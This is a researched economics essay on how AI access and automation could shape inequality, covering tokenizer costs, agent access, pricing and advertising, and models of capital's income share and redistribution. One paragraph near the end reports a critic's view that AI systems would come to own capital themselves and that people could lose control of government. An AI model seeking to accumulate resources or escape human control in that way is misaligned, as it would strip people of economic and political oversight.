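Claude's usage is a poor guide to AI use as a whole, because Claude has fewer users than ChatGPT and isn't available in China. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), which covers more products, estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in richer countries used AI tools in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in poorer ones. These figures were up from 22.9% and 13.1% in the first half, so the gap widened slightly. Microsoft starts with data from devices that run its own software and adjusts for people who don't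 use them, so its figures are least reliable where most people have only a phone.

AI use differs between countries for many reasons besides income. Microsoft estimated AI use at 64% in the United Arab Emirates and 28% in the United States, though the two countries are about equally rich. Government campaigns, schooling and internet access also differ between countries.

ChatGPT has spread faster in poor countries than either of these comparisons suggests. According to OpenAI's summary of work by Chatterji and colleagues, the number of users was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones by May 2025. But a high growth rate is easier to reach from a small base. Going from 1% of adults to 4% quadruples the share of users, while going from 30% to 45% raises it by only half but adds five times as many users per thousand adults.

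### Languages

Many of the world's poorer people speak languages in which AI works less well and costs more. Companies charge for AI by the token, a piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) points out that the number of tokens in a sentence changes when it is translated. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov and colleagues, 2023) reports differences of up to 15 times between languages.

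Suppose an answer takes 500 tokens in English and 2,500 in another language. At $10 per million tokens, the English answer costs half a cent and the other costs 2.5 cents. The longer answer also takes more time to arrive, and the model can process fewer pages at once in that language. Developers have reduced these differences since 2023 by adding tokens for more languages.

The quality of answers has also improved. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 85.5% of questions correctly on a broad exam in English and 62% on a machine-translated version in Telugu, an Indian language with more than 80 million speakers. In 2025 GPT-5 scored about 90% in Hindi and 81% in Yoruba, a language of Nigeria and Benin, on a professionally translated version. These are multiple-choice tests, so the scores are weak evidence of whether a model understands a farmer's dialect over a bad phone line.

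Most Hindi speakers are poor by world standards, yet language models do well in Hindi. The amount of text available for training seems to matter more than what the speakers can pay. Poverty still has an indirect effect, because people who can't afford books or internet access produce less text.

Weaker performance probably reduces use. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra et al., 2025) looked at countries whose main languages have little text online. The share of people using AI there was about 20% lower than income, internet access and similar factors would predict. These countries may differ in ways the study didn't measure, so language may not explain the whole gap.

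### Unequal access to AI agents

A chatbot answers questions, while an AI agent carries out a task with many steps, such as comparing suppliers and placing an order. In *Agentic Inequality* (2026, first circulated in October 2025), Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues argue that agents could create larger inequalities than earlier technologies did. They divide access to agents into three parts.

- **Availability** is whether someone can use an agent at all. An agent may be legal and on sale in a country but still out of reach for someone who can't afford it, doesn't speak a supported language or doesn't know how to direct it.
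- **Quality** covers an agent's intelligence, speed, reliability, manner and access to other software. Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and access to software to matter most, because an agent that can't connect to a bank or a booking system can only give advice.
- **Quantity** is how many agents someone can run at once.

Anthropic's prices show how quality and quantity trade off. Suppose a task requires an agent to read a million tokens and write 100,000. Sacra lists the prices of three models:

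| Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Cost of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $3 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $6 |
| Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | $15 |

With $20, a person could run Fable once or Sonnet six times. If Fable succeeded 80% of the time and Sonnet 40%, six attempts with Sonnet would include at least one success about 95% of the time, provided the attempts failed independently. Several cheap agents can therefore beat one expensive one, as Sharp and colleagues say. They also note that agents of the same kind tend to fail in the same ways, which reduces the benefit of running more of them. The user must also be able to tell which attempt worked, which is easy for a program with tests but hard for legal advice.

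A company with $300 for the same task could run Fable twenty times. Whether that harms the person with $20 depends on the task. If both are filling in tax returns, the company's extra agents don't hurt the person, and a cheap agent may be good enough. If they are negotiating with each other or competing for the same contract, the better-equipped side gains and the other loses. Sharp and colleagues see agents as different from earlier technologies because agents compete directly with each other, and because using many of them is more like directing a workforce than using a better tool.

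Rich people could already hire lawyers, accountants and assistants to compete for them. If a $3 agent does part of a $300-an-hour lawyer's work, the poorer side may gain more, because it had no lawyer before. Sharp and colleagues accept that cheap agents could narrow gaps, for example by helping people claim benefits or check whether a price is fair. Their paper sets out what to look for but doesn't measure which effect is larger.

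Equal access to AI may not bring equal benefits. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis et al., 2024) reports a trial that gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser on WhatsApp. On average, it made no clear difference to business performance. Owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial did about 15% better with it, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems. The AI only gave advice, so a capable agent that could also act on it might help the struggling owners more.

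### Free, cheap and open models

Most people who use AI pay nothing for it. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, about one in eight people in the world, and Google's Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users, according to Sacra. Few earlier products reached so many people within four years of launch.

The price of a given level of ability has also fallen quickly. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* (Maslej and colleagues) estimated that using a model about as good as the original ChatGPT cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022 and 7 cents two years later. Prices for the best models have fallen less, and an agent's task uses far more tokens than a chat does. But competition is still pushing prices down. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributed OpenAI's recovery partly to "aggressive price cuts", and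 Sacra reported that Anthropic estimated its own cuts had reduced quarterly revenue by about $600 million.

AI companies also charge different people different prices, which most of the models of inequality and invention leave out. In the earlier example, where 20 rich people would pay $30 and 80 poor people would pay $10, a firm that had to set one price earned $800. If it could charge the rich $30 and the poor $10, it would serve everyone and earn $1,200. OpenAI did something similar in 2025 when it launched ChatGPT Go, a cheap plan, in India for 399 rupees a month (less than $5), while its standard plan cost $20 in the United States. A firm that can do this has much less reason to give up on poorer customers.

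But the cheaper version is usually worse. A company wants to keep the customers who pay $200 a month, so it can't let the free plan become too good. Sharp and colleagues expect broad access to basic agents but lasting inequality in the most valuable uses.

Open-weight models limit this. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the model, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) compared models using benchmark scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. He calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. By comparison, an American drug patent lasts 20 years from filing. If competitors can sell something nearly as good after three months, customers who can't afford the newest model don't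 have to wait long for a similar one.

Some published models are too large to run on a laptop. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Sacra. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, more than forty times what a good laptop has. Most people would have to use it through a company that runs it for them. But many companies can offer the same model, so none can charge much more than it costs to run.

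These facts are strong evidence against the idea that only the rich will have AI, and they also support Hayek's view that what rich buyers pay for first soon reaches everyone else. They matter less for what gets developed, because an open model that trails closed models by three months does so on the tasks that closed developers chose to work on. Corn that resists the American rootworm is of limited use in Kenya at any price, and the same could be true of an AI system that knows American tax law but not Kenyan land law. This concern applies less to AI than to seeds, since one model can do many things its developers never planned.

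### What advertising changes

Sacra reported that OpenAI has started testing advertisements in the free and Go versions of ChatGPT, while Anthropic has promised to keep them out of Claude. Moore argued that charging users directly has probably held back the use of AI, and that advertising could fund access for people who don't pay.

With advertising, people who can't pay can still use the product. But the developer's income then depends on what advertisers will pay to reach them, which depends largely on what those people can spend. Facebook is the best-known example. In the last quarter of 2023, the last period for which its parent company Meta published these figures, it earned the following amounts per user:

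| Region | Revenue per user in the quarter |
|---|---|
| United States and Canada | $68.44 |
| Europe | $23.14 |
| Asia-Pacific | $5.52 |
| Rest of the world | $4.50 |

A user in the United States or Canada brought in fifteen times as much revenue as one in Africa, Latin America or the Middle East. A company would therefore have fifteen times as much reason to develop a feature that keeps a million more North Americans using its product as one that keeps a million more people in those other regions.

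AI also costs more to supply than a page of photos. Someone who gets 300 answers a month, each 500 tokens long, uses 150,000 tokens. At $10 per million tokens, that costs $1.50 a month, or $4.50 a quarter, which is all that Facebook earned per user in its poorest region. A developer would use a cheaper model for free users, and its own costs are lower than the prices it charges, so chatbots can probably make money from advertising almost anywhere. Agents are harder to fund this way, because a single $3 task would use up two-thirds of that quarterly revenue.

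Advertising is therefore likely to give poor people a basic product without giving developers much reason to design for them. A basic product is still worth a lot, as radio and television were when advertising brought them to poor households.

### Projects for poorer users

Some projects have started from the needs of poorer users, and a few have measured what happened.

In Nairobi, the clinic chain Penda Health and OpenAI tested a tool that checks clinicians' decisions during a visit and warns them of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment among clinicians who had the tool. Patients' reports of recovery did not clearly differ between the two groups. The study is large and took place in ordinary clinics,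 but OpenAI helped run it, and the reduction in errors matters only if patients eventually do better.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in which secondary-school students in Nigeria's Edo State used a chatbot in teacher-guided after-school lessons for six weeks. They scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a final test than students who weren't selected, a large gain for such a short programme. The other students got no extra lessons, so the trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from the chatbot and how much from the extra teaching. The test also covered knowledge of AI, which the lessons taught directly.

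In 2025 India's government texted monsoon forecasts based partly on AI models to about 38 million farmers. What farmers should plant, and when, depends partly on when the rains will arrive. In *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*, Burlig and colleagues (2024) tested a similar forecast, made without the newer AI models, in 250 Indian villages. Farmers planted less land when the forecast was worse than they had expected, and spent more on their crops when it was better. This is good evidence that farmers use forecasts, but it doesn't show how much the AI models add.

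The farmers don't pay for the forecasts, and the Kenyan patients and Nigerian students didn't pay to develop the models behind their tools. Business customers, subscribers and investors had already covered most of that cost. Adapting an existing model is far cheaper than developing a drug, so a charity or a ministry can afford it even though it could never have paid for the original research. A clinic chain in Nairobi that could not have commissioned GPT-4 was able to work with OpenAI to turn a later model into a tool its clinicians would use.

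## Models of an economy in which AI does most of the work

Most of the businesses that pay for AI today sell to people who live on wages. If AI did most paid work, wages could shrink, and most income would go to the people who own the machines. Nobody has data on an economy like that, so economists use models to work out whose wants it would serve.

AI is still far from doing most of the work in the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that labour's share of income had fallen to 52.8%, the lowest since records began in 1947. It attributed the productivity gains behind the fall to older automation, cautious hiring and capital spending rather than AI.

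### Mass markets without a middle class

*Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) builds on Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny's model, in which people buy the goods they need most urgently first, and factories can charge no more than it costs to make the same goods by traditional methods. In Saint-Paul's version, each factory needs a fixed number of skilled staff, however much it produces.

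AI then replaces all the skilled staff. This saves each owner money, but the skilled staff were also customers. Suppose unskilled workers can afford the first 100 goods on the list and skilled workers the first 200. Once AI does the skilled jobs, every worker earns an unskilled wage, and only a few rich owners still buy goods 101 to 200.

A tax on profits, paid out equally to all workers, can bring some of these markets back. The number of goods that factories mass-produce is then

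l / (cO(1 − t) + cN × t)

Here l is a worker's income from unskilled labour, cO and cN are the unit costs of the old and new methods, and t is the tax rate. If l = 1, cO = 1 and cN = 0.2, a 50% tax raises the result from 1 to 1.67, or from 100 goods to 167 if 1 stands for 100 goods. The tax on the first 100 goods pays for 40 more, the tax on those 40 pays for another 16, and so on until the total reaches 167.

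| Tax on profits | Goods workers can buy | Profit per good after tax | Total profit after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0.80 | 80 |
| 25% | 125 | 0.60 | 75 |
| 50% | 167 | 0.40 | 67 |
| 75% | 250 | 0.20 | 50 |

The maker of good 50, a necessity, sells to everyone whatever the tax rate, so it wants no tax. The maker of good 150 sells nothing to workers without a tax. It would choose a rate of about 42%, which is just enough for workers to afford its product. (A "luxury" in this model is anything an unskilled worker can't afford without help, so it could be a dishwasher.)

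No luxury maker would hand out the money on its own, because workers would spend nearly all of it on other firms' products. Luxury makers need a tax that makers of necessities also pay.

Saint-Paul assumed that owners control the government, and compared two ways they might do so. If one owner decides, the result depends on what that owner sells. If owners bid for the policy they want, the makers of necessities win and the tax rate falls to zero. Moving from no tax to a 50% tax would cost the makers of the first 100 goods, the necessities, 0.40 each, or 40 in total. The makers of the other 67 goods would gain 0.40 each, or about 27 in total, which is too little to outbid the makers of necessities.

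Owners could also ban AI and keep the skilled jobs. A luxury maker with the power to decide would usually prefer AI with a tax to a ban, unless the government couldn't collect enough. Under bidding, owners block AI only if they expect high taxes to follow it, for example because of popular pressure, or perhaps if they value staying in business for its own sake, since AI without redistribution would close many of their factories.

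In the model in *Towards a Political Economy of Automation* (Jacobs and Zamparelli, 2025), ordinary people vote too. Because wealth is more concentrated than the ability to work, one vote per person leads to less automation than would maximise output, while one vote per dollar may lead to too much. In both this model and Saint-Paul's, the amount of automation depends on who has political power as well as on what the technology can do. AI companies' record in the 2026 midterms suggests that money wins political contests less reliably than it does in Saint-Paul's model.

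Several of Saint-Paul's other assumptions favour his result. He assumes that only a factory's existing owner can use AI to run it. If a newcomer could run a competing factory with a cheap open model, competition would push prices down and workers could buy more without any tax. He also assumes that workers own no shares, so they get none of the profits. Finally, he assumes that AI replaces every skilled worker but no unskilled ones, which leaves out robots.

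The largest omission is the owners' spending. Saint-Paul ignored it when working out which goods factories make, because he assumed there were too few owners to justify mass-producing anything for them. But in the example without a tax, owners receive 44% of all income. Factories need only a fifth of the workforce to make the first 100 goods, and since everyone in the model has work, the other four-fifths must be making things for the owners by traditional methods.

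### Whether demand collapses or moves

That example shows the difference between two claims that people often confuse. One is that without wages nobody will be able to buy what AI produces, so total spending will collapse. The other is that spending will continue, but owners will do the spending and will buy different things.

Every dollar a firm takes in becomes somebody's income, as wages, profit, interest or rent. Suppose an economy produces $100 billion, of which workers receive $60 billion and owners $40 billion. After automation it produces $140 billion, with $10 billion going to workers and $130 billion to owners. If the owners spend $70 billion on themselves and invest $60 billion in robots and data centres, firms can sell everything they make. But workers' purchases have fallen by five-sixths, so a company that sells cheap shoes may go bankrupt even though the economy has grown by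 40%.

Total spending can still fall short for a time. Rich people save a larger share of their income, and if they try to save more than firms want to invest, some goods go unsold and factories stand idle. Keynes studied this problem. Giving money to poorer people is one remedy, because they spend more of each dollar, but lower interest rates or more public spending can also help.

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that if AI caused mass unemployment, governments would need policies such as a wealth tax and a basic income, partly to "sustain aggregate demand for the goods produced by AI". They also want these policies to limit inequality, which is the stronger reason because an economy could run at full capacity for decades while producing very little for most of the people in it. Owners or workers who are counting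 on a collapse in sales to force redistribution may therefore be disappointed.

### When owners receive nearly all the income

Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel consider the extreme case of this possibility in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). The title refers to Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, which argued that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. As owners accumulated more machines, each extra machine was worth less because there were only so many people to operate them, and wages rose.

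If robots needed no operators, owners could keep adding machines without running short of workers. The share of income that goes to owners, historically 20% to 40% in rich countries, would then approach 100%.

The distribution of income would then resemble the distribution of wealth, which is much less equal. The US Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and probably above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. By comparison, the highest national Gini coefficient on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Many middle-class families have most of their wealth in a house, which can't be used to make robots or AI.

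| Americans ranked by wealth | Share of publicly traded shares, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Bottom half | 1% |

If all income came from shares owned in these proportions, and everyone spent the same fraction of their income, the top tenth would account for 93% of spending. An average household in that group would spend about 120 times as much as one in the rest of the population, compared with perhaps three to five times as much today. Profit-seeking firms would then have little reason to develop products for the other 90%.

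The gap could also keep growing. Suppose one family has $10 million, earns 10% a year and saves all of the return, while another has $100,000, earns 8% and spends half of the return. After 50 years the first has about $1.2 billion and the second about $710,000. The second family has seven times its starting wealth, but the first has gone from being 100 times as rich as the second to about 1,650 times as rich.

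Families sometimes lose their fortunes, which limits inequality in Moll and colleagues' model of automation. Trammell and Patel expect such losses to become rarer, because trusts can stop heirs from spending the money and AI can manage it well. Large investors also have better access to private companies, which held 19% of US corporate capital at the time of their essay, up from 8% in 2000.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy in which production needs machines and instructions for running them. People and AI can both supply the instructions, but once AI can supply all of them, instructions become plentiful and machines become scarce. If a country has 100 robots and enough software to run 1,000, another robot is valuable but another copy of the software is worth nothing. Nearly all income therefore goes to the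 owners of physical capital, including robots and computer chips. Taxes on wages would raise very little, so Growiec and colleagues favour giving everyone a share of the capital, or paying a basic income out of taxes on it.

Automating nearly every task doesn't guarantee that owners end up with all the income. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, studied an economy that approaches full automation and derived a condition for when they do, which depends on the forces that set wages and returns on capital as well as on automation itself. Suppose people do the last 10% of tasks and receive 10% of income. If machines take over half of those tasks, labour's share falls to 5% only if spending on each remaining task stays the same share of income. If customers can't do without the remaining tasks and spend twice as large a share of income on each,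 labour keeps its 10%. For cases where owners do get everything, Bond and Kremens found that a basic income funded by taxes was the better of the remedies they compared.

### Replies to the prediction

The most common reply to Trammell and Patel is that people will always want some things from other people, such as live music, sport or a human nurse. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, Trammell conceded that even a mild preference of this kind could be enough. His example gives a person's satisfaction as

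10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human work the person buys. Machines can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and people only 1. But the supply of human work is limited, and each extra machine-made good adds less than the one before. If L stays at 1 while K grows from 1 to 5 to 10, the share of spending that goes to human work rises from 9% to 52% to 99%.

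Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to fall towards zero in the long run, for three main reasons. First, things other than human labour also stay scarce, including beaches, minerals and patented products. Second, some spending has no natural limit, because people want to outdo a rival in a lawsuit or a war, or want to live longer. Third, inventors keep finding new things for machines to make. People in Mongolia came to buy cars and phones, for example, whereas an economist there in the year 1000 might have predicted that they would get tired of horses, cheese and yurts and eventually spend all their money on songs.

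The last reason is the most convincing, and it depends on the direction of innovation. Coca-Cola's original drink made up over half of US soda sales in 1940 and makes up under a fifth now, because other companies developed new drinks. If capital owners have most of the money and like machine-made novelties, inventors will work on those and labour's share of income will fall. But nobody knows how much of people's preference for human company would remain after an enormous research effort to develop alternatives. Labour's share could also stay high because a few star performers earn a great deal, which would do little for everyone else.

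Wages can be high even when labour's share of income is low. As Trammell points out, Italians earn only a small part of the world's income, but they earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world. If total income grew a hundredfold and labour's share fell from 50% to 5%, total wages would be ten times as high.

Trammell and Patel first argued that a global, progressive tax on capital or capital income was essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. The economist Tom Holden objected that governments could tax what rich people spend instead. Trammell agreed with respect to inequality in after-tax income, and later added that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally, need not discourage saving. Such a tax would leave ownership concentrated, but because firms develop products for people who spend, it could affect which products they develop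 as much as a tax on wealth would.

In a more pessimistic comment on the essay, a critic who has written about gradual human disempowerment argued that AI systems would end up owning the capital themselves, because they would understand the new economy better than human investors. He also doubted that people could keep control of the government. Trammell and Patel had suggested that ordinary people might keep some political power because they could still do great damage, for instance with biological weapons. He answered that such weapons are a greater threat to people than to data centres, and that a state would have good reason to suppress anyone who could use them. The possible loss of control over government is a serious weakness in Trammell and Patel's argument, since all their remedies need a government that acts for the majority.

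### Steering technology or redistributing income

If ordinary people keep political power, their governments can redistribute the gains from AI or try to change what gets invented. Acemoglu's *Nobel Lecture* (2025) presents both as ways for a society to change who gets what.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, asked when it is worth trying to change what gets invented. They identified three properties that make an innovation good for workers:

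- It makes their work more valuable instead of replacing it. The 2021 draft of *Steering Technological Progress* gives the example of intelligent assistants that make people more productive.
- The workers it helps have low incomes, so an extra dollar matters more to them.
- It affects goods that take a lot of labour to produce. More spending on childcare goes mostly to wages, while more spending on electricity goes mostly to the owners of power stations.

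The 2025 version of *Steering Technological Progress* includes a simple model of a robot tax. Suppose 100 workers earn $50,000 each, and the owners of the capital they work with earn as much in total as the workers do. Then a robot becomes available that can do any worker's job for $25,000 a year. No firm will pay a worker more than that, so wages halve. If output depends equally on capital and on work, firms will use 300 robots. A tax of $25,000 per robot would make the robots unprofitable and restore the old wage. Alternatively, the government could allow the robots and give workers some of the owners' gains.

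| Policy | Workers' income | Owners' income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, no tax | $2.5 million | $10 million | $12.5 million |
| Tax that keeps robots out | $5 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| Robots, with $2.5 million transferred | $5 million | $7.5 million | $12.5 million |

The transfer is better if it costs nothing to carry out. But taxes discourage investment and cost money to collect. If owners lost $2 for every dollar that reached a worker, they would have to give up $5 million, and the transfer would be no better for them than the robot tax. If they lost more than $2 per dollar, the robot tax would be better. This is why Korinek and Stiglitz found that steering is more useful where social safety nets are inefficient.

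They also found that the benefits of steering first rise and then fall as technology makes labour less valuable. Suppose steering can raise a worker's wage by 10%, and the alternative is to give the worker the same amount through taxes and benefits. As wages fall, people need larger transfers, and each extra dollar of transfer wastes more. But 10% of a smaller wage is also less money. The figures below are illustrative:

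| Yearly wage | Gain from steering | Waste per dollar transferred | Waste avoided by steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $4,000 | 5 cents | $200 |
| $20,000 | $2,000 | 30 cents | $600 |
| $2,000 | $200 | 60 cents | $120 |

Past some point, steering saves too little to justify its costs, and the government should rely more on redistribution. Korinek and Stiglitz add that any remaining steering should aim less at making workers productive and more at improving people's lives. For example, a government might support research on a disease or on loneliness even if it created no jobs.

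*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) explains why redistribution can in principle leave every worker better off. Suppose AI raises the pay of one group from $100,000 to $180,000 and cuts the pay of an equally large group from $50,000 to $40,000. An 18.5% tax on the first group, paid to the second, would leave them with about $147,000 and $73,000, the same two-to-one ratio as before AI. If AI later changed their pay to $300,000 and $30,000, keeping that ratio would take a tax of nearly 27%, and both groups would still be better off than before AI. The paper assumes that people work just as much whatever the tax rate, which becomes less plausible as the tax rises.

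One objection to steering is that governments can't tell which inventions will help workers. Software that reads X-rays might replace radiologists, or it might make scans so cheap that hospitals need more radiologists. Companies that wanted a subsidy would say that all their products assist workers. This objection, which is Hayek's point about local knowledge again, is strong against choosing individual products but weaker against broad measures, such as ending the tax advantage that machines have over workers. Governments also already influence the direction of research when they decide which projects to fund.

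Steering can also slow growth. If it cut annual growth from 2% to 1.5%, total income after 50 years would be 22% lower. Workers would still earn slightly more if steering had kept their share of income at 65% instead of 50%, but everyone who depended on other income would have less.

Redistribution has a similar problem in an economy that runs on capital. Suppose owners earn 20% a year and reinvest all of it. Their capital grows sixfold in ten years, but only fourfold if the government takes a quarter of their income and gives it to people who spend it. Capital can also move abroad. An investor who sends all new money to a country with lower taxes would need more than a decade to move most of a fortune there at today's returns, but only about a year at a return of 100% a year. Trammell and Patel therefore think effective capital taxes would need international agreement, which would be very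 hard to get.

They consider permanent steering hopeless for a different reason. As long as wages keep rising with the economy, a machine that can replace a worker becomes more profitable every year, so someone will eventually build it. If they are right, steering can only delay full automation, but even a delay could be valuable. Korinek and Stiglitz's 2022 slides explain that their work began from the possibility that large-scale redistribution is politically impossible, or that paid work is good for people apart from the money. People who still have jobs can also strike, which may help them win a fair tax system before they lose that power.

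### What rich countries owe to everyone else

A national tax doesn't help people in countries that own few robots or data centres. Poor countries have often grown faster than rich ones by combining their plentiful labour with imported machines and methods. Trammell and Patel expect this kind of growth to slow or end if machines no longer need workers. Selling minerals or oil would not make up for the lost growth in most countries, because natural resources account for only about 5% of world income, and foreigners often own them.

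Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone in the world has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies such as AI, and that this claim goes beyond a chance to buy them. They offer five arguments, based on human rights, beneficence, the luck of birth, the shared history of knowledge, and injustice in the world economy.

The argument from human rights is that people are entitled to basics such as food, health care and education, and that technology is often the best practical way to provide them. If a government can't provide them, the duty may pass to whoever is most able to help, which could include technology companies. But the argument applies only until people's basic needs are met.

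The argument from beneficence has no such limit. It holds that a company should do an enormous amount of good if it can do so at little cost to itself. Advanced AI is expensive to develop, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the cost is small compared with the possible benefit to the world. That is true of the cost to humanity, but a company that gave away most of its revenue could not pay for the next model. Their argument therefore works better for sharing existing technology than for paying to invent it.

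A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a rich country. According to the argument from luck, nobody chooses where to be born, so people with good luck should help to make up for others' bad luck. Someone who accepts this could still ask why the help should be technology instead of money. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that technology is an especially powerful cause of differences between countries, and that it can sometimes get around the failures of institutions. Mobile phones, for example, have brought poor people information and business opportunities with few of the difficulties of foreign aid.

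Two inventions illustrate the stakes. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births, and kept them secret for over a century to protect their business. In 1959 Volvo developed the modern seat belt and let other manufacturers use the design for free. The belt has probably saved at least 250,000 lives in the United States alone. Volvo could afford this because it made its money from cars. Neither case shows how to pay for research that only poor people would use.

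About one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day. Doubling the incomes of these 800 million people would cost at most about $900 billion a year, which is less than 1% of world output. If AI made the world several times richer, the same help would cost a much smaller share of its income, so cost would be even less of an obstacle than it is now. However, rich countries have just made their deepest ever cuts to health aid.

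### If AI makes goods very cheap

The optimistic reply to all these models is that people may not need much money. If AI and robots cut the price of everything by 95%, an income of $2,000 would buy what $40,000 buys now. A family could then live well on a small basic income or a little stock, even if it received only a tiny fraction of the world's income.

Cheap research would also weaken the main argument that inequality affects what gets invented. If AI cut the cost of the research behind the $4 drug from $500 million to $50 million, the drug would pay for itself with 12.5 million patients instead of 125 million. Small or poor groups could get products of their own, and a charity with a modest budget could commission products that once took a large company to develop. Saint-Paul's model supports this conclusion, because a factory with almost no fixed costs can make money from very few customers.

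This reply is strong for goods that are mainly information, such as software, lessons or medical advice, but weaker for things that stay scarce. Suppose the family with $2,000 spends half of it on rent, and rent stays the same while the prices of other goods fall by 95%. The remaining $1,000 buys what $20,000 would have bought before, but the home is no better. If richer people bid the rent up to $1,800, the family has $200 left, which buys what $4,000 would have bought before.

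Land as a whole is not very scarce. For the price of a typical American house, about $411,000, a buyer could get more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Land near other people is scarce, but that may matter less if people no longer have to live near their work. Energy could become scarce if robots and data centres multiply quickly, although cheap robots could also build more power stations.

Computing power matters most for the direction of research. In Growiec and colleagues' model, computers and robots are scarce, and their owners can charge whatever the highest bidder will pay. Suppose a month on a large cluster of computers would produce either a drug that poor patients could pay $40 million for or a treatment to slow ageing that rich patients would pay $4 billion for. If there is only one cluster, its owner will sell the month to the company with the ageing treatment, even if the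 drug would cost very little in electricity and staff.

The poor patients would then have to wait until a cluster had no more profitable use. The wait could be short if owners keep building clusters, and the patients might eventually get the ageing treatment too, since everyone ages. But if owners keep thinking of new things they want, the $4 drug could go undeveloped for a long time because richer buyers had outbid its patients for the computers, even though the patients could cover every other cost of the research.
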